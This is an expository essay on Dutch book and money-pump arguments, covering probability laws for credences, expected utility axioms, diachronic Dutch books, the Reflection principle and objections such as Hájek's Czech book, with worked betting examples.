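# Dutch Book Arguments and Whether Incoherent Agents Have Preferences

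## Credences, preferences and what it means for them to be coherent

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person finds individually acceptable but that together lose them money however things turn out. Philosophers and statisticians use such bets to argue that degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. A parallel argument about preferences uses the money pump, a series of choices in which people follow their own preferences and end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Both arguments concern attitudes that look unremarkable individually but do not fit together.

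Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example of a preference cycle. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in both cases prefers the cup with less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three and, having a sweet tooth, prefers three. So this person prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. A *Dutch Book Arguments* supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of incoherent belief. Someone is 51% confident that a statement is true and 51% confident that it is false, so their credences sum to 1.02. If they pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false, they spend $1.02 and receive exactly $1.

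Philosophers disagree about what such examples prove. Some conclude that rationality forbids incoherence. Others go further and say that someone whose rankings are circular has no preferences among those options, or that a single inconsistency makes all options equally good. The central question is whether a person who gives up coherence still has preferences and, if so, how much structure those preferences keep.

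Dutch book arguments date to 1926, when the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in his essay "Truth and Probability" that a bettor could make a book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. Vineberg notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* that Ramsey mentioned this only in passing, and scholars still argue about what he meant to show. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the idea independently, and in 1937 he called degrees of belief that are safe from such a book "coherent". In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage joined this work to the theory of preference in *Foundations of Statistics* (second edition 1972), taking his view of probability mainly from de Finetti and his theory of utility from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) report that Savage's system is widely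 accepted, with some criticism, as the normative foundation of decision under uncertainty in economics and Bayesian statistics. The money pump appeared a year after Savage's book, in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, where Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) imagined a Mr. S. with cyclic preferences among three academic jobs and a department head who charges him for each switch. They credited the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation.

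### Credences and the laws of probability

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. Savage allowed that two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different credences in the same proposition.

Betting is the usual way to give the number a practical meaning. A bet on a proposition H has a stake, S, and a price, qS. The buyer pays qS and receives S if H is true and nothing if H is false, for a net result of S − qS or −qS. With a stake of $10 and a price of $7, someone who bets on rain gains $3 if it rains and loses $7 if it does not. If this person would be willing either to buy or to sell the bet at that price, the fraction q, here 0.7, is their betting quotient for rain. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, expresses the same condition in odds, so that a person indifferent between the two sides of a bet at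 3 to 1 has a betting quotient of 0.75.

De Finetti identified credences with betting quotients, which are prices for bets. It is safer to keep the two apart, because a credence is a state of mind, and someone who disapproves of gambling can have one without ever offering a price.

The laws of probability, applied to credences, are these:

1. No credence is below 0 or above 1.
2. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has a credence of 1.
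3. If A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

The second and third laws rule out having a credence of 51% in a statement A and 51% in its negation. A and not A cannot both be true, so by the third law the credence in "A or not A" is the sum of the credences in each. "A or not A" is a tautology, so by the second law its credence is 1. The two credences must therefore sum to 1, but here they sum to 1.02.

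The laws restrict how credences fit together but put very little restriction on which ones to have. A person can have a credence of 0.99 that the moon is made of cheese without breaking any of them, as long as they have a credence of 0.01 that it isn't and their other credences also obey the laws. In another respect, the laws are demanding. Vineberg points out that some authors extend the second law from tautologies to all logical truths, and others to all necessary truths, such as "nothing is both red and green all over". Savage accepted that the idealised person of his theory, whose behaviour is always logical, could not be uncertain about any mathematical proposition that a calculation can decide, a standard that no real person meets for a remote digit of π.

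Credences are coherent if they satisfy the laws of probability. De Finetti defined coherence in terms of betting, but the Dutch book theorem and its converse imply that the two definitions agree, given suitable restrictions on the bets. Probabilism is the view that rational credences are coherent in this sense, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats it as fairly uncontroversial by the standards of philosophy.

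### Preference, indifference and preferential gaps

A preference is a comparison between options. An option may be a sure thing, such as a cup of coffee with two lumps of sugar, or a lottery that yields different outcomes with different probabilities. The basic relation is weak preference, written X ≽ Y, which means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. There are four possible attitudes, because the agent may have X ≽ Y only, Y ≽ X only, both or neither.

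| X ≽ Y? | Y ≽ X? | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for X, written X ≻ Y |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for Y, written Y ≻ X |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| No | No | Preferential gap |

Indifference and a preferential gap are easy to confuse, because in both cases the agent strictly prefers neither option. They can be distinguished by slightly improving one option. Suppose someone has no strict preference between two pots of money that each hold ten dollar bills. If a bill is added to one pot, the person will prefer that pot, and if a bill is removed from it, they will prefer the other. The person is indifferent between the original pots, because any small change to either one creates a preference. Now suppose the person also has no strict preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to either one may well not make them prefer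 it. In that case, the person did not rank the egg and the album exactly equally, and has a preferential gap between them.

Gustafsson tests for preferential gaps by making an option slightly worse instead of slightly better. A souring of an option is a version that is slightly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. He stipulates that a preferential gap remains after at least some sourings, because unless small changes affect gaps and indifference differently, the distinction between them has no consequences for choice. If we relabelled every indifference of a perfectly coherent agent as a gap and changed nothing else, the agent would be no easier to exploit.

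A person's choices alone do not reveal which attitude they have. Someone who must take either the egg or the album will take one, perhaps by tossing a coin, whether they have a gap or are indifferent. A pair of options that a person has never thought about is not necessarily a gap. Gustafsson understands a preference as a disposition to rank two options a certain way if one were to compare them. His analogy is a calculator, which has a procedure for working out sums rather than a stored list of them. A gap exists when the agent would compare the options and still rank neither as high as the other.

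### The four axioms of expected utility theory

Preferences are coherent when they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. In the standard version there are four.

Completeness is the axiom that for any two options X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. It allows indifference and excludes preferential gaps, so the person with the egg and the album violates it.

Transitivity is the axiom that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Cycles of strict preference violate it, but so do some milder patterns that contain no such cycle. A version of the coffee drinker who cares only about taste is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but strictly prefers three to one. For this person, one lump is at least as good as two, and two are at least as good as three, but one is not at least as good as three.

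The remaining axioms concern lotteries. One of them, Independence, requires that if X ≻ Y, then a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise is strictly preferred to one that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise, for any p above 0 and below 1. Gustafsson's example of a violation is a person who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, in order not to risk getting nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since now there is a risk of getting nothing either way. Many people would find both preferences natural, but together they violate Independence, because the second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each. This mixing reduces the chance of $1 million from certainty to two thirds, and the chance of $3 million from one half to one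 third.

Continuity excludes options that are infinitely better or worse than others. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, the agent must prefer a lottery between X and Z over Y when the chance of X is high enough, and prefer Y over the lottery when that chance is low enough. Someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, violates the axiom if they would not accept any chance of death, however tiny, for the second bar. People who cross a busy road to a sweet shop seem to accept roughly this kind of gamble. Davidson and colleagues thought the restriction might trouble people who believe in a supreme good or evil beyond comparison with anything else.

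### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern are the source of the central result about these axioms. An agent's preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that for any options X and Y

X ≽ Y if and only if Σ p(o in X) · u(o) ≥ Σ p(o in Y) · u(o),

where each sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and p(o in X) is the probability of o under option X. The number u(o) is the utility of the outcome, and each sum is an expected utility. An agent who satisfies the axioms thus ranks options as a maximiser of expected utility would.

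Davidson and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a congressman called Wright, who wants federal money for schools and wants to withhold it from districts that practise racial discrimination. The full bill has a one in three chance of passing, but without the anti-discrimination clause it is practically certain to pass. Wright ranks the full bill first, the weakened bill second and defeat third, but he cannot decide what to do from that order alone. Suppose the weakened bill lies halfway between the other two in his preferences, so that the utilities are 2, 1 and 0. Pressing for the full bill is then worth 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0, or 2/3, and he should settle for the weakened bill, which is worth 1. He should hold out for the full bill only if the step from the weakened bill to the full one matters more than twice as much to him as the step from defeat to the weakened bill.

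The utilities come from the agent's preferences. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, the axioms guarantee a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery with chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst. This p is the outcome's utility. Independence allows the agent to replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent, until every option reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome. Transitivity preserves the ranking through these replacements, and the agent prefers whichever option has the higher chance. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Davidson and colleagues compare them to longitude, where geographers had to choose a zero meridian and a unit before they could assign numbers.

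The converse of the theorem also holds. Expected utilities are real numbers, and one of any two real numbers is at least as great as the other, so a ranking by expected utility has no gaps. A person with even one preferential gap is therefore not an expected-utility maximiser.

This is a representation theorem, which connects a pattern of preferences with a numerical description of it. It does not imply that anyone computes utilities before choosing, and it does not concern losing money, so it holds even for an agent who never trades. Showing that violating an axiom is costly or irrational takes a further argument, usually a money pump, with its own premises about how the agent chooses. The theorem also takes probabilities as given and places no restriction on credences. The Dutch book theorem likewise places none on preferences, so someone with coherent credences about the weather could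 still have cyclic preferences among coffees.

### Three ways of giving up coherence

A philosopher may deny that coherence is a norm of rationality. Vineberg discusses people who have no idea whether some complicated formula is a logical truth. If it is, the stronger versions of the second law require a credence of 1, yet a credence of 0.5, or no definite credence, seems to fit their evidence better. Gustafsson, by contrast, argues that rationality requires all four axioms for preferences, though he concedes that his argument for continuity is not quite a money-pump argument. Whoever is right, denying the norm doesn't change the philosopher's own preferences, which may be perfectly coherent.

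A person can accept coherence as a norm and still violate it. Savage asked his readers to judge each proposed rule by how they would react if they noticed themselves breaking it, and he admitted that he had caught cycles in his own preferences. When people violate coherence, one can doubt whether they have preferences at all, or only a tendency to choose one thing over another.

Finally, a theorist may replace an axiom with a weaker one. Davidson and colleagues modestly weakened completeness by requiring comparability only within a given set of alternatives, which allows for someone who can make no sense of asking whether the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. A weaker form of independence forbids a mixture from reversing a strict preference but allows it to produce a tie. For credences, a theorist can similarly replace single numbers with a set of priors, meaning several probability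 distributions that the agent holds at once. An agent who satisfies weaker axioms may be quite orderly. The person with the egg and the album can prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg without it, leave both unranked against the album, and never break transitivity. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem no longer supplies a utility function for such a person, so describing their preferences takes other mathematics.

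## How incoherent credences lead to a sure loss

According to the Dutch book theorem, if betting quotients violate the laws of probability, then some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a net loss. Such a set is called a Dutch book. The theorem is only about prices and payoffs, and it doesn't settle whether someone who could lose in this way is irrational.

In the proof, the agent names a betting quotient for each proposition, and the bookie then chooses the size of each stake and who buys. Negri (2018), in *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability*, writes the agent's net result from a bet with stake S and quotient q as S(v − q), where v is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. If S is negative, the agent sells the bet. The net result of several bets is the sum of these terms, given the package principle, the assumption that an agent who accepts each of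 several bets singly should accept them all together.

### The proof, law by law

The first law keeps quotients between 0 and 1. Someone with a quotient of −0.1 for rain will sell a $1 bet on rain for minus 10 cents, which means they pay the bookie 10 cents, plus another $1 if it rains. Someone with a quotient of 1.2 will pay $1.20 for a bet that returns at most $1.

The second law sets the quotient for a tautology at 1. Someone with a quotient of 0.9 for "it will rain or it will not" will accept 90 cents for a bet that is certain to cost them $1. If their quotient is 1.1, they will buy the same bet for $1.10.

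| Proposition | Quotient | Agent's side of a $1 bet | Net if it rains | Net if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −0.1 | Sells | −$1.10 | −$0.10 |
| Rain | 1.2 | Buys | −$0.20 | −$1.20 |
| Rain or no rain | 0.9 | Sells | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Rain or no rain | 1.1 | Buys | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Exploiting a violation of the third law, additivity, takes more than one bet. Suppose a football fan has quotients of 0.3 for a draw, 0.4 for a home win and 0.6 for "a draw or a home win". A match cannot be both a draw and a home win, so the last quotient should be 0.7. The bookie sells the fan a $1 bet on the draw for 30 cents and a $1 bet on the home win for 40 cents, and buys from the fan a $1 bet on "a draw or a home win" for 60 cents.

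| Result | Bet on draw (bought) | Bet on home win (bought) | Bet on either (sold) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | +$0.70 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | −$0.10 |
| Home win | −$0.30 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 | −$0.10 |
| Away win | −$0.30 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | −$0.10 |

The fan has paid 70 cents and received 60 before the match begins, and will lose 10 cents whatever the result. After a draw or a home win, the fan collects $1 on one bet and pays out $1 on another. After an away win, nobody owes anything. If the quotients are x and y for the two events and z for the disjunction, the fan's total is z − x − y in every case. If z is greater than x + y, the bookie reverses all three bets. With a z of 0.8, for instance, the fan would receive 70 cents and pay 80.

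Each bet is fair by the fan's own quotients, and the sure loss appears only when the bets are combined. The bet on the draw has an expected value of 0.3 × 70 cents minus 0.7 × 30 cents, which is zero, and the other two bets also have an expected value of zero.

Negri's proof of additivity also covers events that can happen together. In every possible case, the truth values of "A or B" and "A and B" add up to the same number as the separate truth values of A and B. If the agent buys one pair of bets and sells the other, the payoffs cancel and only the difference in price remains. An agent might have quotients of 0.5 for rain, 0.5 for wind, 0.7 for at least one of them and 0.2 for both. This agent will buy the first two bets for $1 in total, sell the other two for 90 cents, and lose 10 cents whatever the weather.

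### The converse theorem

In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that when an agent's betting quotients obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those quotients loses in every case. This matters because the Dutch book theorem would give nobody a reason to be coherent if coherent agents were just as exposed to Dutch books.

The proof treats the agent's quotients as probabilities, so each bet has an expected value of S(q − q), or zero, whatever the stake and whichever side the agent takes. Expected values add, so any set of these bets also has an expected value of zero. An expected value is a weighted average of the results in the possible cases. If the agent lost in every case, that average would be negative, so the agent must break even or win in at least one case.

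If the fan corrects the quotient for "a draw or a home win" to 0.7, the three bets in the table cancel out. The bookie might try other bets, such as selling the fan a $10 bet on the draw and buying from the fan a $10 bet on the home win. The fan then gains $11 from a draw, loses $9 from a home win and gains $1 from an away win. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the fan's average gain is zero. The bookie can change which results lose the fan money, but cannot make the fan lose on all three.

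An agent with coherent credences can still accept what Negri calls a weak Dutch book, a set of bets that can lose but cannot win. For example, someone with a credence of 0 that a coin will land on its edge will give away a bet that pays $1 if it does. They lose $1 if the coin lands on its edge and gain nothing otherwise. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, a post on the blog M-Phi, also states the converse theorem for weak books, but that version holds only for agents with a positive credence in every possible outcome.

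### The general result and its geometry

The proof of additivity above works only if the agent has a quotient for the disjunction as well as for its parts. Suppose another fan has quotients of 0.5 for a home win, 0.4 for a draw and 0.3 for an away win, and has never considered any combination of them. The bookie can still make a sure profit, because the fan will pay $1.20 for the three bets and exactly one of them will return $1.

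A more general result covers cases like this. Take any finite set of propositions A₁ to Aₙ, with quotients q₁ to qₙ, and list the possible worlds, meaning the combinations of truth and falsity that could occur. Let vᵢ(w) be 1 if Aᵢ is true in world w and 0 if it is false. Then exactly one of the following is true:

- Some probability distribution p over the worlds fits the quotients, so that qᵢ = Σ p(w) · vᵢ(w) for every i, where the sum runs over the worlds.
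- Some stakes S₁ to Sₙ guarantee a loss, so that Σ Sᵢ(vᵢ(w) − qᵢ) < 0 for every w, where the sum runs over the bets.

The two cannot both be true, because a distribution that fits the quotients gives every set of bets an expected value of zero, as in the converse theorem. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* shows that one of them must be true, using a geometric method it credits to de Finetti.

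Each world becomes a point whose coordinates are the truth values of the propositions. For "draw", "home win" and "draw or home win", in that order, a draw is the point (1, 0, 1), a home win is (0, 1, 1) and an away win is (0, 0, 0). These points are the corners of a triangle. Every point in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, so the weights form a probability distribution over the three results. The points in the triangle are therefore exactly the coherent quotients. The point (0.3, 0.4, 0.7) is in the triangle, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, but the first fan's quotients, (0.3, 0.4, 0.6), are outside it.

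The bookie can find the stakes by subtracting the nearest point of the triangle, roughly (0.27, 0.37, 0.63), from the fan's quotients, which gives about (0.03, 0.03, −0.03). With these stakes, the fan buys equal bets on the draw and the home win and sells an equal bet on the disjunction. This is the book in the table, on a smaller scale. The bookie can multiply all the stakes by any positive number, so the size of a guaranteed loss means little without a common scale for stakes.

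The same method works for any number of propositions. Let c be the agent's quotients, c* the nearest coherent point, and the stakes S the arrow from c* to c. In world w, the agent's net result is the dot product of S with the arrow from c to w, which is negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. The coherent points form a convex shape whose corners are the possible worlds. If the arrow from c* to some corner formed an angle of less than 90 degrees with S, a short step from c* towards that corner would stay inside the shape and end closer to c, so c* would not be the nearest coherent point. The arrow from c* to each corner must therefore be at least 90 degrees from S. Since c lies further along S than c* does, the arrow from c to each corner is more than 90 degrees from S, and the agent loses in every world.

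### What makes a loss sure

The theorem implies a loss only if the agent places the bets and someone settles them. Defining a "sure" loss is harder. Vineberg points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the converse theorem fails if "sure" is defined too broadly, and the original theorem fails if it is defined too narrowly.

The sentence "if Bob has a beard, then someone has a beard" is a truth of logic but not a tautology in the narrow sense, because its truth does not depend only on words like "or" and "not". If the second law covers only tautologies, an agent can obey all the laws with a quotient of 0.9 for this sentence, and then sell for 90 cents a bet that must pay out $1. Extending the second law to all logical truths rules out this example, but not the same loss on "nothing is both red and green all over", which is a necessary truth but not a logical one. Even extending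 the law to all necessary truths leaves out contingent truths that people know. A person may know the result of yesterday's match but have a credence of 0.95 in it. This breaks no law of probability, but anyone else who knows the result can profit without risk. One way to save the converse theorem is to count a loss as sure only if it does not depend on contingent facts, such as match results.

Suppose instead that a loss is sure only when someone can foresee it. A mathematician in 1990 might have had a credence of 0.9 in Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved a few years later. If the second law covers necessary truths, this credence was incoherent, and a mathematician who sold the bet for 90 cents was bound to lose 10 cents. But nobody in 1990 could have known that, so on this definition the loss was not sure and the Dutch book theorem is false. A mechanical test for sure losses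 would have a similar problem, since no procedure can decide for every sentence whether it is a logical truth.

The general result avoids these mismatches by fixing the list of possible worlds in advance. A loss is sure if it happens in every world on the list, and a quotient must be 1 if its proposition is true in every world on the list. The theorem and its converse then both hold, and the disagreement is about which worlds to include. Vineberg discusses a proposal by Richard Pettigrew (2020) to include the worlds that are possible from the agent's own point of view. On this approach, the person who doubts a result they know is open to a Dutch book in the relevant sense, but the mathematician of 1990 is not. The choice of logic also matters. Negri proves a similar theorem for a logic in which some sentences are neither true nor false, so "A or not A" is no longer certain.

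Both theorems concern finite sets of bets, and matters are less clear when there are infinitely many. In a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, an agent who has the same credence in each ticket winning must set that credence at 0, because any positive number, added to itself often enough, exceeds 1. Yet the agent is certain that some ticket will win. These credences obey the third law, which covers only finitely many events at a time, but they violate countable additivity, which extends the same rule to an infinite list of exclusive events. A bookie can exploit them by getting a free $1 bet on every ticket from the agent, who will owe $1 when one ticket wins. De Finetti and Savage still declined to require countable additivity of rational agents, and Vineberg finds an even spread of credence at least acceptable when nothing favours one possibility over another. Nobody could place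 and settle infinitely many bets, so the loss is purely theoretical. Vann McGee (1999) constructed another infinite book, against agents who spread their credence over infinitely many possibilities and whose utilities have no upper limit. Every bet in it has a positive expected value, yet together they guarantee a loss. If such agents are rational, an infinite book is weak evidence of a defect in anyone's credences.

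### A Dutch book over time

The laws of probability constrain credences at a single time, and conditionalization is a norm for changing them. Under this norm, an agent who learns E and nothing more should set their new credence in each proposition A to their old conditional credence in A given E, which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents who plan to update in any other way, and Paul Teller first reported it in print in 1973.

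Suppose a team is about to announce whether its best striker will play. A fan has a credence of 0.5 that she will play (E) and a credence of 0.6 that the team will win (A) given that she plays, so the fan's credence that both will happen is 0.3. If the team announces that she is playing, conditionalization requires the fan to have a credence of 0.6 in a win. But this fan distrusts good news and plans to have a credence of only 0.5.

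Before the announcement, the bookie sells the fan three bets at the fan's own prices:

1. For 30 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the striker plays and the team wins.
2. For 30 cents, a bet that pays 60 cents if the striker does not play.
3. For 5 cents, a bet that pays 10 cents if the striker plays.

If the announcement is that she is playing, the bookie buys a fourth bet from the fan that pays $1 if the team wins. The fan's credence in a win is now 0.5, so the price is 50 cents.

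| | Striker does not play | Striker plays, team wins | Striker plays, team does not win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$0.30 | +$0.70 | −$0.30 |
| Bet 2 | +$0.30 | −$0.30 | −$0.30 |
| Bet 3 | −$0.05 | +$0.05 | +$0.05 |
| Bet 4 | none | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Total | −$0.05 | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |

Bets 1 and 2 together amount to a bet on the team at 60 cents, with a full refund if the striker does not play. If she plays, the bookie buys this bet back for 50 cents. Without bet 3, the bookie would therefore make 10 cents if she plays and nothing otherwise. Bet 3 splits the profit between the two cases, so the fan loses 5 cents in both. In general, the loss is P(E) multiplied by the difference between the conditional credence and the planned one. If the planned credence is higher than the conditional one, the bookie reverses the bets. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987. In a setting like this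 one, a bookie has no such strategy against an agent who plans to conditionalize, provided the bookie knows no more than the agent.

The bookie needs to know the fan's plan in advance. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that a bookie cannot exploit someone who changes their mind when the news arrives without having planned to. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, gives the example of a rational agent who buys a $1 bet on a proposition for 60 cents, receives unfavourable evidence, and then buys a $1 bet against it for 60 cents. This agent is certain to have lost 20 cents, but no bookie could have arranged the loss beforehand, because the evidence might have been favourable. The Dutch book is therefore an argument against planning to depart from conditionalization, which is weaker than an argument that everyone must conditionalize. If the agent is unsure whether they will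 follow their plan, the bookie can sometimes compensate with a side bet that pays if they don't.

### What the agent might learn

In the striker example, the fan will learn either that the striker is playing or that she is not. Gallow shows that Lewis's argument depends on this feature. The propositions the agent might learn must form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true. If more than one can be true, a bookie can make a sure profit even from an agent who conditionalizes.

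In a simplified version of one of Gallow's cases, an object in a closed room is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and the agent has a credence of one third in each. The agent knows that they will learn either that the object is green or that it is a sphere, and nothing more. Learning that it is green eliminates the blue sphere, while learning that it is a sphere eliminates the cube. Either way, conditionalization raises their credence in the green sphere to one half. So the agent will sell a bet that pays $1 if the object is a green sphere for 33 cents beforehand and buy it back for 50 cents afterwards, a sure loss of about 17 cents.

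One reply is that the agent has overlooked some evidence, because being told the colour and not the shape is itself evidence. Suppose the agent is certain to learn the colour if the object is the green cube, but equally likely to learn the colour or the shape if it is the green sphere. An agent who takes this into account will keep their credence in the green sphere at one third, and the bookie makes no profit. According to Gallow, Lewis thought that an ideally rational agent's possible evidence would always form a partition. Gallow doubts this, citing Timothy Williamson's argument that inexact perception can give us evidence that overlaps with what we might have perceived instead.

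If Gallow is right, conditionalization conflicts with the premise that rational agents are never open to a Dutch book over time. Under conditionalization, new credences depend only on the old ones and on what the agent actually learns, but whether a bookie can exploit the agent also depends on what the agent might have learned instead. Gallow raises the same difficulty for Richard Jeffrey's more general rule, which covers experiences that change an agent's credences without making the agent certain of anything.

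The standard argument also assumes that the evidence is true. In *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, Pettigrew (2023) credits this observation to Michael Rescorla, who responded with an improved Dutch book argument. The striker example shows the problem. Suppose the team announces that she is playing and the fan becomes certain of it, but she injures herself in the warm-up and the team loses without her. Bets 1 to 3 cost the fan 5 cents in total, bet 4 earns 50 cents, and the fan finishes 45 cents ahead.

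### The Reflection principle

The most serious doubts about Dutch books over time come from a parallel argument for Reflection, a principle van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Michael Goldstein had given a similar argument a year earlier. According to Reflection, an agent's credence in A, given that their later credence in A will be r, should be r. An agent who violates the principle expects that their later credence, if it takes a certain value, will be too high or too low.

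The bookie can reuse the bets from the striker example. Let E now be the proposition "tomorrow my credence in A will be 0.5". Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and a credence of 0.6 in A given E, although Reflection requires the latter to be 0.5. The first three bets have the same prices as before. If E is true, the agent will sell the fourth bet for 50 cents, because their credence in A will then be 0.5. The agent loses 5 cents in every case.

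Yet it often seems right to violate Reflection. William Talbott's example is a woman who has just eaten spaghetti for dinner, as she does about one night in ten. She expects to have forgotten the meal in a year, when her credence that she ate spaghetti tonight will probably be 0.1. This gives her no reason to doubt it now, so her credence should stay at about 0.99 even on the supposition that it will later be 0.1. But she would buy a $1 bet on the spaghetti for 99 cents tonight and sell it for 10 cents next year. David Christensen imagines someone who has taken a drug that will soon make them confident that they can fly. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, describes someone who may feel sure, after ten drinks, that they can drive safely. These people would be foolish to adopt their future opinions now, and Spohn (2023) regards it as well known that Reflection holds only under restrictions.

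Critics conclude that if the method yields a false principle here, its success with conditionalization proves little. It is difficult to accept one argument and reject the other because the two norms are so closely related. Suppose an agent will learn one proposition from a partition and plans to become certain of it. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* explains that this agent plans to conditionalize exactly when their present credences are a weighted average of their planned credences, a condition that is itself a form of Reflection. The counterexamples all involve a change of credence that is not a response to evidence, such as forgetting or intoxication. This explains why Reflection fails in those cases, but the bookie constructs the bets in the same way whether the agent expects to learn something or to forget it.

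Philosophers have looked for a relevant difference between the two books. Christopher Hitchcock suggested that a book counts against an agent only if the bookie needs no information that the agent lacks. This may exclude the book in the spaghetti case, where the bookie has to remember what the woman has forgotten, but not the one in Christensen's drug case, where the agent's memory is intact. R. A. Briggs (2009) proposed asking whether the same bets would lose money in possible worlds where the agent has different credences. The bets against someone who plans to violate conditionalization lose in those worlds too, but the bets against a violator of Reflection do not lose in some of them. Briggs concluded that violating Reflection shows only self-doubt. Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, replied that this test makes the standard for coherence too strict and misclassifies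 some cases of self-doubt.

Rescorla (2022), in *Reflecting on diachronic Dutch books*, argues that people who violate Reflection do not face a sure loss once we define "sure loss" properly. He argues that they only seem to face one because philosophers have considered too narrow a range of betting situations. Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, keeps both arguments. On this view, violating Reflection departs from ideal consistency but may still be the most rational thing to do in bad circumstances.

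The fan now has both a conditional credence of 0.6 and a plan to adopt 0.5, while the woman who will forget her dinner only predicts her later credence and does not endorse it. If a Dutch book is meant to expose a conflict within an agent's attitudes at one time, only the fan clearly has such a conflict. Vineberg similarly locates the tension in adopting a deviant rule, but thinks it is less like ordinary inconsistency than a violation of the laws of probability is. She is also not satisfied with any of the proposed ways to distinguish good Dutch books from bad ones. When van Fraassen (1995) answered critics of Reflection, his new argument for it did not rely on Dutch books.

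## What a sure loss shows about rationality

The Dutch book theorem concerns prices and payoffs, so turning it into a norm for credences takes further premises. Philosophers disagree about what those premises should be, and in 2018 the blog post *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* could point to no satisfactory statement of the argument. Hájek (2008), in a handbook chapter also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, starts from a version that runs roughly like this:

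1. A person's betting quotients equal their credences.
2. If someone's betting quotients violate the laws of probability, there is a Dutch book at those quotients.
3. If there is a Dutch book at someone's quotients, a bookie can make them lose money whatever happens.
4. Anyone whom a bookie can exploit in this way is irrational.

The conclusion is that people with incoherent credences are irrational. The second premise is the theorem, and critics have attacked the other three. It is also unclear what kind of irrationality the argument establishes. Losing money is a practical failure, while probabilism is normally a view about what it is reasonable to believe. David Christensen imagined a Thought Police that tortures anyone who violates the laws of probability. Everyone would have an excellent practical reason to be coherent, but the torture would not make incoherent beliefs any less reasonable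 as beliefs.

### Incoherence as a way to lose money

On the most literal reading of the Dutch book argument, incoherence is bad because it costs money. But the football fan with betting quotients of 0.3 for a draw, 0.4 for a home win and 0.6 for "a draw or a home win" loses 10 cents only if they take all three of the bookie's bets, and they can refuse the last one or not bet at all.

Somebody also has to offer the bets. Hájek notes that even a kindly fool could sell the fan the same three bets by accident, but most people never meet anyone who offers them. He compares the danger to that of a painful death in Venice, which only people who go there face. That is hardly a reason to stay away, because what matters is how likely such a death is. A sure loss is also sometimes the better option, as when someone gives up a penny for certain to avoid a 99.9% chance of losing a million dollars.

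Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried in 1976 to rule out these ways of avoiding a loss by imagining a person who has to bet and cares only about money. The person posts betting quotients, and an opponent chooses the stakes and the sides. Vineberg replies that even here a loss is not guaranteed. The opponent may choose the sides that make the person win, or may miss the Dutch book because it depends on a very complicated logical truth. Posting coherent quotients is prudent, though, if the opponent wants to win and plays perfectly.

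But the quotients it is prudent to post may not match the credences it is reasonable to have. Suppose the person must post a quotient for a long formula that they know is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but they don't know which. An opponent who knows the answer is sure to profit if they post 0.5, whereas if they post 0 or 1 they may happen to be right and lose nothing. Their evidence still supports a credence of about 0.5. So the situation that makes a loss most likely also gives them a reason to post a quotient that isn't their credence, contrary to the first premise.

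### The Czech book

In his best-known objection, Hájek grants that bets will be on offer but asks why only the losing ones should count. If the bookie takes the other side of all three bets, the fan sells the separate bets on a draw and on a home win for 70 cents in total, buys the bet on "a draw or a home win" for 60, and ends up 10 cents ahead whatever the result. Hájek calls such a set of bets a Czech book. Every Dutch book becomes a Czech book when the two sides swap places, so incoherent people are open to sure gains exactly when they are open to sure losses. At their own quotients, coherent people are open to neither. If the possible loss is a reason to be coherent, the possible gain looks like an equally good reason to be incoherent.

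Hájek repairs the argument by including every bet that the agent regards as fair or favourable. The usual version includes only bets at exactly the agent's own quotients, which the agent regards as fair. But anyone who would pay 30 cents for a bet on a draw would gladly pay 25, so the argument should cover favourable bets too.

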